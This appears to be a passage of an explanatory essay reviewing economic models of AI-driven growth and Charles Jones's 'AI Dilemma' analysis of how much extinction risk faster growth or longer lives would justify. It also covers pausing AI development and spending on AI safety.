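This equation has the same form as g = γn, with γ equal to Φ/(1 − Φ). Automation has raised γ from one-third to 19, but long-run growth is still γ times population growth. If the population grew by 0.4% a year, about the average that the UN's projections imply until the peak in the 2080s, long-run growth would be 7.6% a year. If the population stopped growing, long-run growth would be zero. If it shrank, income would still stagnate, but at a higher level. Under Jones's earlier formula, if income grows by 2% a year at first and the population falls by 1% a year, income levels off at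 roughly 6.7 times today's level when γ is 19, compared with 1.9 times when γ is one-third.

When Φ is above 1, each round of gains is larger than the one before, and growth explodes even if the population is constant. AI takes the place of population growth only in this case. If the whole economy improves like computers, Φ is 2.06 in the March version. The explosion is still slow. A rule of thumb in the paper, 1/((Φ − 1) × initial growth), gives 23 years until income becomes infinite, but the full simulation takes almost 40 because machines need that long to take over the last weak links.

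Population also matters if some tasks always need people. Economic growth then depends on how fast people get better at those tasks, and in the model that improvement comes from new ideas. Without population growth, economic growth fades because the flow of new ideas does.

The value of 0.95 is too close to 1 to settle whether growth would eventually explode if past patterns continued. Φ depends on capital's long-run share of income, which the paper gives as 0.36, although the parameter values it lists imply 0.41. With 0.41, Φ would be about 1.13, and past patterns would also lead to explosive growth. Φ could instead be lower than 0.95 if the measured automation rate is too high. Halving that rate and changing nothing else reduces Φ to about 0.57, which implies long-run growth of 1.3% a year.

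### Why some expect much faster growth

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, accepts the approach as a way to measure past automation but doubts that it captures what is new about AI. One objection is that companies will aim their research at whatever is holding them back, whereas in the model new ideas improve machines across all tasks. But companies had the same incentive in the past, so the historical automation rate already reflects it. The objection is stronger if AI makes it easier to direct research at particular tasks.

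Coey also doubts that ideas will remain as hard to find, since AI may help scientists find and combine earlier work. Because Φ is so close to 1, this could change the long-run result. Lowering β from 3 to 2.8 would raise Φ from 0.95 to about 1.02, enough for growth to explode with a constant population. But this would have little effect in the coming decades. By the paper's rule of thumb, an economy growing at 2% would take more than two thousand years to reach infinite income.

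Two of Coey's other suggestions affect the timing more. The first concerns the model's single stock of ideas, which means AI cannot improve itself faster than it improves everything else. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that it may be doing so. The second concerns the division of tasks. In the model, each task goes either to a machine or to a person, but people often work with AI. If AI made people better at the tasks that machines cannot do alone, human work would improve by more than 0.5% a year and hold back growth less. Jones and Tonetti chose that 0.5% "via introspection", to fit the low baseline in their historical data. Coey also proposes adding "digital workers" whose numbers grow with investment, but this changes less than it seems to, because an AI that takes over a programmer's task already counts as a machine in the model.

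*Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a post on the Bayesian Investor blog, forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest simulation. Jones and Tonetti give examples of work that seems likely to need people for several decades, such as looking after a confused dementia patient at night or rewiring an old building. The blogger, who heard Jones speak at a conference, thinks general-purpose robots will arrive around 2030, and so expects AI to outperform people by about then at any such task that matters for growth. The blogger also points out that the historical data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from AI systems that can transfer what they learn from one task to another.

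The blogger accepts that Jones's model would produce very fast growth if robots came that soon, so they disagree mainly about when robots will come. The case for 2030 assumes that AI's rapid progress on computer tasks will extend to physical work, and adds some promising results in robot dexterity. Jones would reply that physical tasks have taken longer than expected before. DARPA, the American military's research agency, held a race for self-driving cars in 2005, and more than twenty years later the cars are still spreading. His fastest simulation already assumes that every kind of machine improves as quickly as computers have.

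The blogger also argues that ε stops mattering once human labour is no longer the weak link, and expects limits such as energy to constrain growth instead. But a low ε means that any scarce input holds back output, human or not. Conversable Economist notes that AI will not create more land or natural resources. Jones and Tonetti's model includes only machines and people, so even its explosive simulations leave these limits out.

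## How much risk of extinction faster growth would justify

None of these growth models includes the possibility that AI kills everyone. Jones adds it in *The AI Dilemma* (Jones 2024), where he asks when society should use an AI that makes people much richer but might end humanity. The figures below come from the working paper version (Jones 2023) unless another source is named.

Jones assumes that AI raises growth to 10% a year, five times the American trend, a high figure he chose to give AI the benefit of the doubt. In his semi-endogenous theory, the number of researchers, human or machine, would have to grow at least five times as fast as before. With γ at one-third, it would have to grow by 30% a year.

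### How long to run a dangerous AI

In the simpler of his two models, society chooses how many years, T, to run the AI. Each year of use raises consumption per person by g and has a probability δ of killing everyone. To keep the mathematics simple, all the growth and all the risk arrive at once. Either everyone dies, or people enjoy the higher consumption for ever. Society wants to make the following as large as possible:

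e^(−δT) · u(c)

The first factor is the chance of survival. The second is the utility of consumption c after T years of growth, where death has a utility of zero.

One more year of AI puts a share δ of that utility at risk, a loss of δ · u(c). It also raises consumption by a share g, a gain of g · c · u′(c), where u′(c) is the utility of one more dollar. Society should stop when the loss equals the gain, which happens when

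v(c) = g/δ, where v(c) = u(c)/(c · u′(c))

Here v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. A typical estimate for the value of the life of a 40-year-old American with 40 years left is $10 million, or $250,000 a year. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so v is about 6 today. Population size and the weight on the future cancel out because they multiply the loss and the gain equally.

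If δ is 1% a year, g/δ is 10, and society should run the AI until v has risen from 6 to 10. If δ is 2%, g/δ is only 5, and society should never start the AI because v is already 6. The break-even risk, at which g/δ equals 6, is about 1.7% a year.

How long v takes to reach 10 depends on risk aversion, r, which measures how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. With r = 1, v is 6 + log c, where c is consumption relative to today's. For v to reach 10, log c has to reach 4, which means consumption has to rise 55-fold. That takes 40 years at 10% growth, and the chance of surviving those years is e^(−0.4), or 67%. By comparison, American income per person has risen about 18-fold since 1870.

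With r = 2, utility is 7 − 1/c and v is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption is only 57% higher.

| Risk aversion (r) | Years of AI use if δ = 1% | Rise in consumption | Chance of extinction | Years of AI use if δ = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% | 0 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% | 0 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% | 0 |

The results differ so much because utility has an upper bound when r is above 1 but not when r = 1. With r = 2, an average American's utility is 6 today and can never exceed 7. Unlimited wealth would therefore raise utility by at most a sixth, while extinction would reduce it to zero.

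Jones describes his values for δ as "completely made up". With r = 1, the rule gives 40 years of AI if the risk is 1% and none if it is 2%, so it is little use to anyone who does not know the risk to within a percentage point. Jones cautioned that his results neither predict nor prescribe anything, according to Stanford GSB Insights' *What point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise* (2024).

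Rich and poor people would also disagree about how much risk to accept. With r = 2, someone who consumes half the American average values a year of life at 2.5 years of consumption and, by Jones's rule, would accept a yearly risk of up to 4%. Someone who consumes twice the average would accept at most 0.8%.

The simple model also assumes that there is no growth without AI. Tom Houlden's *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (2024), a summary and extension of Jones's paper, lets the economy grow by 2% a year whenever the AI is off. With r close to 1 and δ at 1%, the optimal time to use the AI falls from 37 years to 15. With r at 2 or 3, society no longer uses the AI at all. Adding this growth matters much less if AI produces 30% growth.

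### Accepting a single gamble

Jones's second model includes this ordinary growth of 2% a year. Society decides once whether to adopt AI permanently, and δ is now a one-time risk that everyone dies immediately. Jones asks how large δ can be before adopting AI stops being worthwhile.

The case of r = 2 shows how the calculation works. Each year counts for 2% less than the one before, 1% because of discounting (net of births) and 1% because people die. If utility stayed at its ceiling of 7 forever, it would be worth 7/0.02, or 350. Without AI, people start 1 unit below the ceiling and close the gap by 2% a year. This gap reduces the total by 1/(0.02 + 0.02), or 25, to 325. With AI, the gap closes by 10% a year and reduces the total by only 8.3, to 341.7. Society should adopt AI if (1 − δ) × 341.7 is more than 325, which is true when δ is below 4.9%.

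| Risk aversion (r) | 10% growth | Infinite income | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite income and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 27% |

Infinite income raises the cutoff for r = 2 only from 4.9% to 7.1%, because 10% growth already brings people close to the ceiling. When r is 1 or less, society should accept any risk short of certain extinction for infinite income. Jones finds this unappealing, and many economists prefer values above 1. The blogger harsimony (2024) puts the measured value of r at around 1.5 in *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*. In Jones's equations, that value gives a cutoff of 10% for fast growth and 17% for infinite income.

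Jones's 2025 lecture, which draws on the published version, gives the cutoff as "2% or less" when r is 2 or 3, lower than the 4.9% in the working paper. Many AI researchers think the actual risk is higher than either figure. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, in which the median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the question.

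The cutoffs also depend on fast growth. If AI raised growth to only 3% a year, the rate that Jones and Tonetti's simulation of past patterns reaches in 2080, the same equations would give cutoffs of 6.5%, 1.5% and 0.7% for r near 1, 2 and 3.

### Why longer lives change the answer

Jones argues that an AI capable of producing 10% growth would surely also find cures for diseases such as cancer. He supposes that the AI halves the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The acceptable risk for r = 2 rises from 4.9% to 29%.

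The utility from consumption has a ceiling, so a person who is already well off gains little from consuming more. That ceiling does not apply to extra years of life, and the same person would gain a great deal from living another century. Jones says that longer life and extinction risk are "in the same units", since both change the chance of being alive.

Almost all of the increase comes from the lower death rate. If AI halved the death rate and left growth at 2%, the cutoff for r = 2 would still be 26%. Even cutting the death rate by one-tenth, with 10% growth, would double the cutoff to almost 10%. Conversable Economist similarly suggests that better health could matter more than AI's effect on growth. The case for taking large risks therefore depends mainly on medical progress, which Jones assumes and does not model.

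It also depends on treating extinction as no worse than the same number of separate deaths. In Jones's models, a 10% chance that everyone dies is as bad as the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person's risk of dying is the same in both cases. Jones acknowledges that many people think extinction is worse, and that treating it as worse could lower the cutoffs.

harsimony tries one way of doing so, which is to make society risk-averse about the total number of people as well as about consumption. Losing everyone is then worse than an equal expected number of separate deaths. In harsimony's example, AI brings infinite income and doubles population growth from 1% to 2% a year. The acceptable risk is 52% if welfare rises in proportion to the number of people, but 8% in the most risk-averse version, in which additional people add almost nothing to welfare.

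Giving more weight to the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk of extinction. If AI does not lengthen lives, the acceptable risk falls, because extinction destroys a more valuable future while the benefit of AI stays limited. When Jones lowers the effective discount rate from 2% to 0.55% a year, the cutoff for infinite income with r = 2 falls from 7.1% to 3.1%. With no discounting, the cutoff falls to zero.

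If AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the cutoff from 30% to 91%. The model holds the birth rate constant, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster forever, and a society that hardly discounts the future places a very high value on those additional people. Jones replies that the argument does not depend on permanent population growth. If the same number of people were born each year and each lived twice as long, a society that did not discount the future would still accept a risk of up to 50%.

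A later version of the model, which Houlden summarises, uses separate rates for how much people discount their own future and how much society discounts future generations. If people discount their own lives by 1% a year and AI halves a 1% death rate, each year of their lives counts for 1.5% less than the one before, instead of 2% less. Infinite income then justifies a risk of about 1 − 1.5/2, or 25%. In his 2025 lecture, Jones added that large risks remain acceptable even if the social discount rate is zero. The 91% figure therefore results more from how the model treats population growth than from concern for the future.

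### Pausing to make AI safer

Jones leaves out the option of waiting. He notes that if safety research can lower the risk, society could delay AI until further research no longer helped, and then decide whether to take the gamble.

Houlden adds the option of a six-month pause to the simple model. He assumes AI produces 30% growth and starts with a yearly risk of 1%, which the pause reduces to 0.95% or 0.9%. In most cases the pause lowers welfare because it delays the growth. It helps only when r is low and either the pause achieves the larger reduction or society discounts the future less. But the possible gain, up to 3.3% of the value of the future, is much larger than the possible loss of around 0.4%.

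He then lets society choose the length of the pause, with the risk falling by 10% or 20% for each year of waiting. At 10%, a pause of five years lowers the yearly risk from 1% to 0.6%, and thirteen years lowers it to 0.27%. Houlden first concluded that pausing was worthwhile only if the risk fell quickly and either r or the discount rate was low. In August 2025 he reported that his code had stopped at choices that were better than similar ones but not the best overall. With the corrected code, a pause is best in more cases than he first reported.

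Houlden warns against taking these numbers literally. He also points out that a pause does nothing unless people use the time to work on safety.

### How much to spend on safety

Jones considers that work in his 2025 paper, where he assumes that companies will develop AI and asks how much society should pay to reduce the danger. He starts with Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%. The United States responded by giving up economic activity worth nearly 4% of GDP. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person of $85,000. Spread over one or two decades, that amount would justify spending 5% to 10% of GDP a year if the money removed the whole risk.

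Money might not remove it, so Jones adds assumptions about how well safety spending works. In his main example, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone in ten years' time. Half of that risk is unavoidable, and each year's worth of GDP spent on safety halves the rest:

risk = 0.5% + 0.5% · (1/2)^X

where X is total spending in years of GDP. People in the model care only about their own lives. Jones calculates that they should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would reduce the risk to 0.67%. The figure is 8.3% if the initial risk is half as large, and 29.5% if people also value one future generation as large as today's population.

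He then ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, including initial risks from 0% to 2%. Spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%, mostly where the risk was small and spending did little to reduce it.

These results are too high for the risks that Jones assumes. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person. It would lower the risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. This is because the model includes the effect of ten years of spending but the cost of only one year. With all ten years of costs included, the best amount to spend in the main example is zero.

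Jones's percentages then apply to risks ten times as large: 8.3% of GDP for a 5% risk of extinction and 15.8% for a 10% risk. The 5% and 10% risks are the median estimates in the survey of AI researchers, so his case for large spending still holds if the researchers are right about the danger and safety spending works as well as he assumes. He has no measurements of how well such spending works.

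In slides from February 2026, Jones argues that the United States could easily justify spending $100 billion a year on AI safety, about a third of 1% of GDP. Over ten years, that would cost roughly $3,000 per person, which would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction by 0.03 percentage points. Jones does not expect AI companies to spend enough themselves, because they are racing one another and most of the danger falls on other people. He suggests taxing the chips that run AI and using the revenue to fund safety research.

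### Weak links and earlier dangers

In his 2026 essay, Jones argues that the weak links that slow AI's benefits may also bring its dangers sooner. Someone might do great damage by breaking only one essential link, for example if they used an AI that is superhuman at programming to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

The formula for weak links shows the same imbalance. With ε at 0.3 and two equally important tasks, halving one lowers output by 38%, while an unlimited amount of it would raise output by 35%. Losing it completely reduces output to zero. The formula leaves out how quickly people could repair the damage or find a way around it, and Jones has not estimated how much weak links increase the risk.

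If he is right, the trade-off in *The AI Dilemma* becomes less favourable, because the extinction risk δ rises before the growth rate g does. With growth at 3% instead of 10%, the simple model's break-even risk falls from 1.7% a year to 0.5%.

Slow growth could also give humanity time to deal with AI's existential risks, since explosive growth might be 75 years away, according to Princeton's summary (2026) of a talk by Jones and Tonetti. Jones wants to use those years to prepare. The delay helps most against dangers that arise only once machines can do nearly everything. It helps much less against a terrorist who uses AI to design a virus, because that requires AI to be good at only one kind of work.
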